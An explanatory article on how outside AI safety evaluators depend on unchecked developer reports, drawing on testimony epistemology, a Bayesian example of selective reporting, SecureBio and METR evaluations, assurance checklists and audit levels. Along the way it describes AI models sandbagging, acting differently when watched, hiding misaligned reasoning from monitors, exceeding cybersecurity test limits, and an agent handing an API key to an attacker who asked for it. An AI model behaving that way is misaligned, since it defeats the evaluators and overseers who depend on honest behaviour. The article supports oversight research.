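# Reliance on unverified reports in multi-party AI safety evaluation

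## What it means to rely on a report that cannot be checked

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model tries to find out whether the model can do serious harm or help someone else do it, for example by breaking into a defended computer network or coaching a novice through making a pathogen. Several parties often share the work. The developer, the company that builds the model, usually tests it first. An evaluator, a person or body outside that company, then runs its own tests or reviews the company's claims. Other people supply single pieces, such as a set of test questions or a flaw they happened to find. A contributor is anyone whose report, data, test item or finding goes into the shared result.

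No contributor sees the whole evaluation, so each builds on what the others state. Many of those statements are unverified reports, meaning that the contributor using them treats them as evidence but has not checked them against the facts, and often could not. There is nothing wrong with that. People hold most of their beliefs about medicine, history and how their cars work in the same way, and philosophers have written a lot about when it is reasonable. AI evaluation has an added difficulty because the party that knows the most about the model also wants to sell it.

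### One claim, from the tester to the reader

Suppose the claim "this model showed no dangerous capability" is about breaking into computer networks. It starts with a tester on the developer's staff, who picks one checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, gives it some tools and sets it three hundred intrusion tasks. Each run leaves a transcript of the model's inputs, reasoning, actions and outputs. Nobody has time to read every transcript, so a model judge, a second language model, scores most of them. At the end of the week, the tester knows that one checkpoint, with those tools and that much time, failed those tasks on that judge's scoring. The tester's manager shortens this to "no dangerous capability" and sends it to the evaluator.

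The evaluator gets the summary and some access to the model. This may be white-box access, which covers the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and internal workings, or only black-box access, which means sending inputs and reading outputs. It sets the model tasks of its own, and the model fails these too. The evaluator has seen these failures for itself, but to turn them into a finding about the product, it needs several facts that it may be able to get only from the developer: that the checkpoint behind the interface is the one customers will use, that no filter blocked its requests before they reached the model, that its tasks were not in the training data, and that none of the developer's internal tests had a worse result. It takes these as given. The developer reads a draft and asks for some redactions, and the evaluator publishes the rest.

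A legislator then reads, under the evaluator's name, that the model showed no dangerous capability. The wording is still the manager's, but the claim now rests partly on observation and partly on hearsay, and the legislator cannot tell from the wording which part is which. An auditor can show the difference by giving an assurance level, which grades how much the audit's conclusion rests on direct evidence and how much on the company's word.

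### Why the report went unchecked, and how it can mislead

Some reports cannot be checked because one party keeps information secret. A developer may withhold its training methods to keep them from a rival. Evaluators have equally good reasons for secrecy, since a developer that saw the test tasks in advance could train the model on them. Other reports cannot be checked because the evaluator lacks access, which can look the same from outside even though nobody has refused anything. The logs may be on machines where the evaluator has no account, or the agreement may allow ten days of black-box use when the check would take forty. A confidentiality agreement may let an evaluator see secret information, but it does not solve a lack of access.

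An evaluator with access to every file may still lack the expertise or time to check a report. In the 2020 handbook chapter *Trust in Science*, Rolin uses two terms from the philosopher Susann Wagenknecht. Dependence on another person is opaque when one lacks the expertise to gather and analyse the evidence oneself, and translucent when one has the expertise but, under a division of labour, took no part in the work. The legislator's dependence on the evaluator is mostly opaque, while the evaluator's dependence on the developer is mostly translucent. This is an advantage because the evaluator's staff know what to ask. Wagenknecht found that scientists in research groups seldom accept a colleague's word without questioning the colleague and comparing the answers with what they already know, so even an unverified report can have received some scrutiny.

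Sometimes a report cannot be checked because the evidence no longer exists. The developer may have overwritten the checkpoint, the logs may have expired after thirty days, or the contractor who scored the doubtful runs may have left and remember nothing about them. Goodwill, money or a court order cannot recover the evidence at that point. Someone needed to decide to keep the records before anyone knew they would matter.

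None of this makes a report false. A misleading report may have any of the causes listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*: lies, deception, error, and ambiguous or misleading expression. In an error, the reporter believes a report that is wrong, as when a model judge scores some successful break-ins as failures and the tester passes the scores on. In a deception, the reporter means the reader to believe something the reporter knows is false. Selective reporting is harder to classify. A tester might run a test twelve times and write a report that is true in every sentence but describes only the eleven clean runs. The tester may have wanted to hide the twelfth run or may have sincerely thought it was botched, and a reader of the report cannot tell which, or even that there was a twelfth run.

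Miller and Freiman observe in *Trust and Distributed Epistemic Labour* that researchers allow for inaccuracy in the reports they receive, so an error alone need not breach trust. They set out Torsten Wilholt's view that a field's standards are conventions about which mistakes to risk, and that fraudulent and sloppy work both break trust by violating them. Testers in AI evaluation can violate such a convention only if one exists, for example on how many times a model must fail before a tester may write "no dangerous capability". Without one, a tester worried about false alarms may stop at ten attempts while another worried about missing a danger may go on to a thousand, and both then write the same conclusion in good faith.

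### Hardwig's account of trust

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the philosopher John Hardwig, who asked in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) how a person can reasonably believe something without holding evidence for it. He answered that the person may have good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons to believe it. The first person's reasons are that the other has made the necessary inquiry and has the training to make it. Hardwig insists that these reasons are not evidence for the claim itself. The case for the claim does not get stronger when one more person hears that an expert has made it, and a chain of such appeals must end with someone who holds the evidence.

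Hardwig's main example is a 1983 physics paper on charmed particles, which are short-lived products of high-energy collisions. It had 99 authors, one of whom, William Bugg, described the work to Hardwig. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator at Stanford took about 50 person-years. Some 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. The collaborators split into five regional groups, went through more than two million photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and isolated 47 in which charm had appeared. According to Bugg, no single university or national laboratory could have done this, and many of the authors would not even know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. Even if one physicist lived long enough to repeat all the work alone, the result would be obsolete well before he finished.

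Hardwig reduces the case to a scheme of five people, which closely fits the claim about the AI model. An engineer at the developer knows that the tested checkpoint is the one the company will release. The developer's release manager takes the engineer's word for this and infers that results on the checkpoint will hold for the product. A tester at the evaluator knows that the checkpoint failed every task. The evaluator's lead author takes the tester's word for the failures and the manager's word for the link to the product, and concludes that the product would fail every task. The legislator takes the lead author's word for that conclusion. Nobody in the chain holds all the evidence. For Hardwig, either people can know things vicariously, without the evidence and perhaps without full understanding, or the group knows the conclusion and no member does. The second answer suits collaborations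 that sign their papers as a group.

Hardwig's "The Role of Trust in Knowledge" (1991) examines vicarious knowledge and, as Rolin reports it, defends the principle of testimony: if a reader has good reasons to believe that a reporter has good reasons for a claim, then the reader has good reasons to believe the claim. The reader therefore depends on the reporter, who Hardwig says needs four qualities. A truthful tester believes what she writes and believes that she has good reasons for it. A competent tester knows what would count as a good reason, which here includes how hard she must push a model before its failures are evidence that it lacks a capability. A conscientious tester pushes that hard on every task. A tester with adequate self-assessment knows where her competence stops, so if she has never broken into a network, she does not certify that a model cannot.

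A lack of competence, care or self-knowledge leads to error, and a lack of truthfulness leads to deception. Selective reporting can occur without any of these failings, because a tester who describes eleven of twelve runs may believe everything she says and have excellent reasons for believing it. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel, 2014) addresses this by defining a trustworthy person as one who reports her beliefs honestly both on request and when they are otherwise relevant to the audience. This definition suits an evaluator much better than one limited to requests, since an evaluator cannot request a test result it has never heard of.

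One reporter in the chain, the model judge, is not a person, so the idea of character fits it poorly. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) extends Hardwig's argument to AI systems in general as sources of information, and calls for them to show demonstrable competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behaviour. Falsifiability looks the most practical of these for a judge, because a person can rescore a sample of the transcripts as long as they are kept.

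Hardwig allows that a layman may rationally refuse an expert's word because the expert has an interest in the outcome, is lying, will not admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. He says such charges matter less between equals, who can test one another's arguments and discover the bias. If that is right, a conflict of interest matters most where checking is hardest, and a developer's report on its own unreleased model is close to the extreme case.

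Jonathan Adler, Elizabeth Fricker and Alvin Goldman, whose case Miller and Freiman summarise, think Hardwig understates what readers know about their informants. They hold that people normally have evidence of an informant's reliability, such as agreement among several sources, an expert's past correct predictions, and signs of sincerity and skill. An evaluator that has worked with a developer on five models surely knows something about its habits. Boaz Miller replies by comparing two cases. In one, a scientist announces a discovery based on sound data, and in the other, the data are defective. The listener has the same evidence about the scientist's reliability in both cases but gains knowledge only in the first, so the difference must lie with the scientist and not in the listener's mind. The reply is sound, but an evaluator can still learn from a developer's record how often its reports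 have been true, even if the record cannot settle whether the current report is. That record can include only reports that somebody eventually checked.

Michel Blais argued that self-interest could take the place of good character in keeping scientific reports honest. He modelled reporting as a repeated game in which honesty can be stable because researchers reward reliable colleagues and punish unreliable ones. Hardwig answered that sanctions for fraud are often absent or ineffective, and that no institution is "people-proof". Karen Frost-Arnold adds that some exchanges happen only once, and that junior researchers are in no position to retaliate. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model may be in the same position.

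Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, argues that scientists need not trust each other. For Machery, to trust a colleague is to act on the assumption that she has good reasons for her report, while to rely on her is to assume only that she can have them and tries to. A baseball manager relies on hitters who miss more often than they hit, and a lost hiker follows a doubtful stranger's directions but asks again when someone else comes along. This fairly describes a careful evaluator. It is less reassuring when the developer is the only source, because the evaluator has no one else to ask. And when the developer profits from a clean result, whether it tries to have good reasons for its report is itself in question.

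Whatever we call this attitude, it has to respond to the facts. Kappel requires that trust discriminate between good and bad sources and that it give way to strong enough signs that a source is unreliable. Machery quotes a laboratory head who did not meet the second requirement. Her postdoctoral fellow had made up his data, and she had stopped reviewing the original data once his first results looked exciting. A company with a launch date welcomes a clean safety result just as much, which can tempt it to stop checking too.

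### How far a clean report should move the reader

Hardwig's claim that a reader's grounds for believing a reporter are no evidence for the thing reported will puzzle a statistician. The disagreement is smaller than it looks. To somebody who has already studied the transcripts, the tester's summary adds nothing. To somebody who has not, the summary is evidence so far as it is likelier to appear when the claim is true than when it is false. Bayes' rule, the theorem for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the revision:

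P(safe | clean) = P(clean | safe) × P(safe) ÷ ( P(clean | safe) × P(safe) + P(clean | unsafe) × P(unsafe) )

Here P(safe) is the prior, the reader's confidence that the model is safe before seeing the report, and P(safe | clean) is the posterior, the reader's confidence after seeing a clean one. Suppose the prior is 90% and a safe model has a 98% chance of getting a clean report. (All the figures are illustrative.) Out of 1,000 such models, 900 are safe, and 882 of those get clean reports. If an unsafe model also gets a clean report half the time, 50 of the 100 unsafe models get one. Then 882 of the 932 clean reports are correct, and the reader should be about 95% sure that a model with a clean report is safe. If an unsafe model gets a clean report only a tenth of the time, 882 of 892 are correct, and the reader should be about 99% sure. The remaining doubt is about five times as large in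 the first case, even though the two reports may be identical.

Much of the 95% also comes from the reader's confidence before any report. A reader who started at even odds would reach only 66% after the laxer report and 91% after the stricter one.

An unsafe model can get a clean report because the test misses the danger or because the reporter leaves out what the test found. These two causes correspond roughly to Machery's "can" and "tries". Suppose the test misses one dangerous model in ten. If the reporter passes on every finding, a tenth of unsafe models get clean reports. If the reporter withholds four in every nine bad findings, half do: of 100 unsafe models, the test misses 10 and catches 90, and the reporter withholds 40 of those 90. If the evaluator persuaded this developer to adopt a perfect test, the number of clean reports on unsafe models would fall from 50 to about 44, and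 the posterior probability that a model with a clean report is safe would rise from 94.6% to 95.2%. Ending the withholding while keeping the old test would raise it to 98.9%. A second clean report from someone else would also help, but it would carry its full weight only if the two reporters do not share blind spots.

Reassurance from the reporter who withholds is worth little, but that reporter's adverse reports are nearly as informative as the other reporter's, provided that false alarms are rare. On the same figures, 18 of the 900 safe models get an adverse report from either reporter. Of the 100 unsafe models, 50 get one from the reporter who withholds and 90 from the reporter who does not. After an adverse report, the reader's confidence that the model is safe should therefore drop from 90% to about 26% in the first case and 17% in the second.

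## What an outside evaluator takes on trust

The evaluator in the invented example needed several facts from the developer before it could say anything about the product, and real evaluators need much the same facts. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited set of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. Before that release, the model was examined by SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes the testers' access in enough detail for readers to separate what the testers saw from what OpenAI told them.

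### One evaluation, step by step

An outside evaluator takes on trust that the model it is given to test is the one the developer will release. SecureBio had several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol, and it published results on one that "was stated to be the representative launch candidate". SecureBio was right to word this carefully, because it could see how the checkpoint answered, but only OpenAI could know whether customers would get the same one. An interface that returns text looks the same whichever model is behind it. The statement could also have become false by launch day if OpenAI kept training the model. An evaluator can rerun its tests after release to see whether the scores have changed, but by then the developer has usually turned on its filters, which could also lower the scores. Statistical fingerprints of a model, or secure hardware, may one day show more directly whether the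 tested and released models are the same.

A developer can prevent harmful answers by training the model to refuse and by putting filters around it that block dangerous requests. OpenAI switched off its biological filters for SecureBio and also supplied a "railfree" version of the launch candidate, which lacked the trained refusals too. On a task about getting genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers run on orders, the ordinary launch candidate refused to try, while the railfree version scored higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. With only the ordinary version, SecureBio would have recorded a refusal and learned nothing about the model's ability to do the task.

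An evaluator can partly check for itself that the filters are off. When SecureBio tested an earlier model, GPT-5.5, in April 2026, it sorted the refusals on one set of tasks into those that came from a filter and those that came from the model, and found none from a filter. Tests with the filters off don't show how the filters will perform once they are back on. SecureBio drew no conclusion about how reliably GPT-5.5 would refuse in deployment, because its comparison figure for the previous model included the filters. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards after the limited release and found that the product refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with more than 90% for the best models on the same test. Its tests before release could not have measured this refusal rate.

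SecureBio knows most about its scores, because its own staff chose the methods and analysed the results. OpenAI still had some influence, since it suggested how to get the best performance from its models. Such advice is useful, and often only the developer can give it. But a developer that withheld its best settings would make the model look weaker than it is, and the evaluator might never notice.

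How the developer trained the model is mostly hidden from the evaluator, which matters for at least two reasons. First, the test questions may have been in the training data. SecureBio forbids developers to train on its tests, and it checks for violations by keeping some tasks entirely private and comparing a model's scores on these with its scores on the rest. A model that does much better on the tasks shared outside SecureBio has probably seen them before. Second, a model may have learned to behave differently under test, and keeping questions private does not prevent this. In a statement quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe nobody is watching.

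The remaining facts are about the company, so questioning the model will not reveal them. The developer's own testers may have had a worse result last month, or an earlier checkpoint may have done something alarming while staff were using it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that covers a company's best-behaved system and misses a riskier one, such as an internal research model or a version built for one customer with different safeguards. The audit's finding is then misleading about the company, even though it is true of the system the auditors saw.

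### What deeper access changes

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between giving an evaluator more access to the model itself, more information about it, and more time with it. This distinction helps to show what an evaluator can settle with each.

Black-box access can include the model's written reasoning, which helps an evaluator tell a refusal from a real inability. It also includes testing a railfree model with its filters off. An evaluator with this access can therefore learn a good deal about what a model can do, provided that the developer supplies the right versions and describes them correctly.

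Intermediate access, usually called grey-box, adds a limited view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text, or some of the activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. Log-probabilities make measurements less noisy because the evaluator no longer has to estimate the odds of an answer by asking the same question many times. They also give the evaluator a more detailed record to compare with the released model, if the developer still provides them after launch.

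With white-box access, the evaluator can inspect all the model's activations and fine-tune the model (train it further). It no longer has to trust that a railfree version has lost its refusals, since it can try to train them away itself. It can also look inside the model for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test).

An evaluator with white-box access to one checkpoint still doesn't know which checkpoint the company will ship, what its internal tests found or what has gone wrong in use. To find out, it needs documents, logs and people to talk to. Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three levels: black-box use with minimal information, grey-box with substantial information, and white-box with comprehensive information. They match these levels to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for developers to give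 evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the term. The levels are convenient shorthand, but they merge model access and information, which the taxonomy had usefully separated. A developer could let an evaluator study the weights but withhold incident records, or do the reverse, and neither arrangement fits a level.

### Checking the developer's tests or running new ones

The facts an evaluator needs also depend on what the developer has asked it to do. In its guide *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts outside assessments into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

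In confirmation, the evaluator checks work the developer has already done. It may rerun some of the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, ask whether the tests measure the danger they are meant to, or follow the whole argument from the evidence to the claim that the model is safe. Rerunning tests is the most direct check and can expose mistakes in the original testing, but it needs a nearly identical model and a full account of the procedure, which the Forum says is often difficult to arrange. A review of documents is easier to organise, but the Forum warns that documents describe the intended design and may not match the system in operation.

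In robustness work, the evaluator uses its own methods, as SecureBio did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or attacks the safeguards as a criminal might. This requires much less of the developer's paperwork. A good robustness test can show that the developer's conclusion was wrong, but not that the developer reported its own results honestly. In the worked example earlier, withheld findings did more damage than a weak test. To find them, an evaluator would have to do confirmation work with logs that include the bad runs.

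In supplementation, outside experts help a developer with its own assessment. A developer without virologists, for example, might ask outside ones to design a test that its staff then use internally. The experts add knowledge, but they are not usually there to question the developer's assessment, so a reader should not count their involvement as a second opinion. Readers often cannot tell whether outside experts were helping with an assessment or questioning it. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents developers publish alongside new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators only in general terms and sometimes leave out their names.

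### Time, payment and publication

An evaluator's agreement with the developer determines most of what the evaluator may do, and Brundage and colleagues say that the public can rarely see the terms of such agreements. SecureBio's disclosures are a useful exception. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed to evaluate Astra, a later OpenAI model, in five business days. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard that SecureBio helped write, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its planned tests and then got four days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often have only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

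A favourable result shows less when the evaluator has had little time with the model. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April. Three of its experts spent about 22 hours in total in open-ended conversation with the model and found that it usually steered away from dangerous requests, though some rewording weakened its refusals. They did not systematically test whether a determined user could get round the safeguards, and SecureBio said it was uncertain about this. A summary that left out this caveat would make the model seem much safer than the evidence shows.

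Redaction can have the same effect. SecureBio lets a developer read the draft and point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then removes. The developer has no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable, and SecureBio promises to say whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions. That promise matters because a reader otherwise can't tell whether a redaction hides a server address or the main finding. SecureBio also withholds details that could help someone cause harm, so the reader relies on its judgement as well as the developer's. Its promise to publish its own report covers results "where public disclosure is appropriate", so some results could go unpublished.

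Evaluators who dislike a developer's terms have little power to change them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator can refuse to take part, but then the public may learn even less. Evaluators also face pressure that isn't financial. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit evaluator, says it takes no payment from AI companies apart from free use of their products. It has disclosed that this free use and its access to unreleased models give it an incentive to keep relations cordial.

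Putting evaluators inside the company could give them the access they need but make it harder for them to stay independent. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would have access much like that of its employees. Accenture already had a separate business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR notes that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict of interest.

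According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026), California's governor signed one law in September that sets standards for independent verification organisations and another that creates a register of evaluators. A group of experts is due to advise in November on whether the state should require embedded evaluators and define an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assemblymember behind both bills, pointed out that evaluators still sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. Standards for evaluators will not by themselves require a developer to offer 20 days instead of five.

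### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies. They think every developer of highly capable models should undergo at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced developers should aim for AAL-2 soon.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several checkpoints, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written assurances | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible now |
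| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Grey-box use of key systems; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; staff interviews | About $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | White-box use of all models; training data; detailed logs; authority to examine any system or decision | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
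| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs across all infrastructure; weights and deployment settings; short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of what the company says. They run their own tests for dangerous capabilities, make a limited attempt to break the safeguards, read what the company gives them and interview a few key staff. They can find a dangerous capability that shows up under standard methods, or a glaring gap between the company's policies and its documents. They are likely to miss a capability that takes skill to bring out, and they have no good way to discover a model or training run that the company has not mentioned.

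AAL-2 is the first level at which auditors base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's internal tests, investigate possible sandbagging, and check that the model they examined is the one in use. They also compare the official release procedure with what staff say happens. These checks should expose careless testing and selective reporting of favourable results. But the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a hidden system outside the sample.

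To reach AAL-3, auditors would have to follow the company's major decisions as they happen over several years, and someone other than the company would have to pay them. They would account for the company's computing power, so that a large secret training run would leave a gap in the records. Brundage and colleagues expect this to catch most concealment. It could still fail if the company tampered with the monitoring equipment or if several parties colluded.

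Auditors at AAL-4 assume that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, use hardware attestation to establish which programs were running, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. This level is meant for uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Even with these measures, auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in the cryptography.

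Brundage and colleagues attach "very high uncertainty" to their cost estimates. The dates for the two upper levels depend on large investments starting soon, and the paper describes AAL-3 as at least very difficult today and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several of the contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, evaluators that could gain from a larger market for audits. These contributors also know from experience how little access evaluators get, which may explain the paper's frank description of AAL-1.

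Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits. It is unclear whether any audit has reached AAL-2 since then, although the period in which they expected it to become practical has passed. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage wrote that his new institute, which promotes auditing of this kind, planned to run pilot audits. Accenture's staff at Anthropic may have the access that AAL-2 requires, but they would also have to reproduce tests, check the deployed model and meet stronger rules on independence. SecureBio had four days with Astra, well short of the usual duration even for an AAL-1 audit.

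### Trade secrets and a stolen key

Developers have good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Charnock and colleagues, who favour wider access, explain that an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture. A dishonest evaluator could use a model without safeguards to help with a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The developer's staff also have to set up and supervise the access, often just before a launch. The Frontier Model Forum concludes that assessors should get only the minimum information necessary, with training data and weights protected.

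The argument for deeper access is that shallow access produces wrong answers. An evaluator may miss a dangerous ability if it cannot get past a model's refusal, or report an ability the model lacks if it has no time to repeat a test. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage the risks of deeper access with measures familiar from other industries, such as temporary accounts, secure reading rooms and interfaces that allow some internal analysis without handing over the weights. They argue largely by analogy and concede that some of the newer privacy tools are not yet efficient enough for large models.

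Developers and evaluators have more reason to disagree about access to the weights than about anything else. A thief would pay a great deal for the weights but very little to learn that an internal test had a worse result than the published one. Confirming which checkpoint went on sale reveals almost nothing. Ten more days of black-box testing also reveal almost nothing, though they may delay the launch. "Minimum information necessary" is a reasonable rule for protecting the weights but a poor reason to withhold these facts or refuse the extra testing. A developer that does so is protecting its schedule or its reputation. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, auditors should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors may.

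The developer also has to trust the evaluator to keep a powerful model under control. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model went beyond the intended limits of a cybersecurity test, partly because of how the tests were set up. Some tests of this kind run with lowered safeguards, so a set-up mistake by the evaluator can matter more than the same mistake by a customer.

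Evaluators also have to keep the developer's credentials safe. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker had stolen an API key, a password-like code that lets software use a company's models. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server meant to be reachable only through a Google login. A flaw in an app built with AI help silently disabled the login, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. The attacker found the server and got the key by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free.

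METR took so long to notice partly because its staff were used to heavy use and strange error messages, especially when testing unreleased models. METR was not paying, so no bill arrived to alert anyone, and there was no way to set a spending limit on that key. Once METR understood what had happened, it cut off the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the developer. The key gave access only to models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to anything sensitive, so METR's internal barriers limited the damage.

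They worked less well in May, when attackers who may have been looking for access to advanced models began probing METR's systems. METR had mistakenly left a query tool open to the public, and the tool had a bug that could expose unpublished data. The database behind it was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but some outputs from sensitive models had ended up there. METR took the tool down after a warning about the attackers, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported the bug.

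Both incidents support giving each researcher as little sensitive access as the work allows, and funding evaluators well enough to employ security staff. They are weaker arguments against giving evaluators access at all, since METR found no evidence that anyone had taken sensitive information in either case. But the developers rely on METR and the security consultants it hired for that conclusion, much as METR has to rely on developers for what happens inside their systems. METR also showed its account to several of the companies before publishing it, and made some minor wording changes at their request.

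## Written assurances, and what makes a false one costly

An evaluator that cannot inspect a developer's systems can ask for a written assurance, which is a formal statement by the developer's staff that certain facts hold. The evaluator has still not verified those facts, but it knows exactly which claims it is relying on. Someone at the company has also had to think about those claims, and there will be a record if any turn out to be false.

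### From assumptions to questions

Suppose a model fails a set of long programming tasks and the evaluator concludes that it cannot do them. The conclusion is wrong if the developer trained the model to do badly at such tasks, if the developer's engineers have a tool the evaluator lacks that makes the model far better, or if the model failed on purpose. For each possibility, the evaluator can write a statement that must be true for its conclusion to be correct, such as "the developer has not trained the model in a way that would hide this ability". The developer then says whether it can confirm the statement, and why.

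In August 2025, METR evaluated whether OpenAI's GPT-5, or a model that might soon follow it, could cause a catastrophic loss of human control. It measured what GPT-5 could do and used AI to review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both results could have misled METR if OpenAI had trained the model in certain ways, so METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence that the measurements and the monitoring were not misleading. METR omitted some details and the exact wording of the checklist from its public report. Sato, who works at METR, wrote that none of the redactions affected the conclusions or tone.

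Three months later, METR disclosed more about what it had asked. Its evaluation of another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, includes a table that pairs each of METR's main assumptions with a summary of what OpenAI asserted. One assumption was that training had not taught the model to hide relevant information. OpenAI asserted that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities and that no direct training pressure had pushed the model to disguise misaligned reasoning (reasoning towards goals its developer did not intend). OpenAI also asserted that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR tested a little of this itself by running the model with OpenAI's Codex software, which seemed to work worse than METR's own. METR wrote that it had not independently verified the other statements and assumed they were true.

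METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains the fullest list of questions, written as ten statements, one of them with four parts. Several concern the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), such as whether METR was seeing the original text or a summary, and whether Anthropic had penalised the model for writing about deception. Others concern access, such as the statement that METR's access and information were enough to get performance comparable to the best Anthropic had seen internally. A few are catch-alls, such as the statement that Anthropic had withheld nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging how dangerous the model's autonomous abilities could be.

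Some of the statements concern only what the company knows. Anthropic could honestly confirm that it knew of no reason to distrust the test results even if one of its engineers had such a reason and nobody had asked her. METR worded the statement about sandbagging more strictly. Anthropic had to confirm that it had not observed the model deliberately underperforming at any point in training. It also had to confirm that it had run monitoring that should have detected this, which a company that had never looked could not honestly do.

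In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) want regulators to require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, to have outside experts judge the justifications, and to halt development where these are inadequate. For an existing model, they name three assumptions: that the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm, that a model which fails the test tasks would also fail at the dangerous ones, and that the evaluators have brought out the model's full abilities. They think many such assumptions cannot currently be well justified, especially for AI systems acting on their own, which might find ways to cause harm that no person has considered.

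These assumptions are mostly of a different kind from METR's. Some Anthropic employees know or can look up whether the company penalised a model for what it wrote, and a written assurance can pass that information on. But nobody knows whether the evaluators have thought of every threat, so a developer's signed statement that they have shows only that the developer is confident.

### The answer that Anthropic corrected

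METR reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed whether Anthropic's models might sabotage the work people gave them, for instance by planting a hidden flaw in code or quietly spoiling safety research. The report concluded that the risk of such behaviour contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR began its official review on 20 August 2025 with a draft that showed the planned redactions. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR could not publish the answers.

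One way METR tested the answers was to ask for interviews with employees who had not seen what Anthropic had written, to get independent accounts. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers on its internal Slack and let METR contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had managed to interview one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, because even if one in five of the relevant employees knew something that contradicted an answer, interviewing one at random would have only a 20% chance of finding it. METR would need 11 interviews for a chance above 90%. These figures assume that interviewees are chosen at random, which volunteers are not.

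METR also asked for details on five topics. Anthropic supplied evidence about how it had checked the accuracy of its monitoring and about a "deceptive AI" persona that staff had seen in early versions of the model. It explained how it estimated the growth in effective computing power between models, although METR could not directly verify the estimates. Anthropic also said it had received no whistleblower reports of noncompliance with its safety policy concerning sabotage.

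The remaining topic was training pressure on the chain of thought. Researchers read a model's reasoning for signs of bad intent. If a developer penalises these signs during training, the model may learn to omit them from its reasoning while keeping the intent. Anthropic had called this pressure negligible in the checklist. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR said its question helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunication about its training methods.

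The correction affected the argument. Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR objected that a model might keep misaligned goals out of its written reasoning by something like habit, especially if training had pushed it that way, and called this a significant issue. METR became slightly less confident in Anthropic's overall conclusion but still agreed with it, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

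Anthropic itself found the mistake. METR asked a good question, but it had no better way to check the second answer than the first. An honest company rechecks its work when it gets such a question, but a dishonest one could simply write a longer answer. METR has acknowledged that its practices would not withstand a developer trying to game the review.

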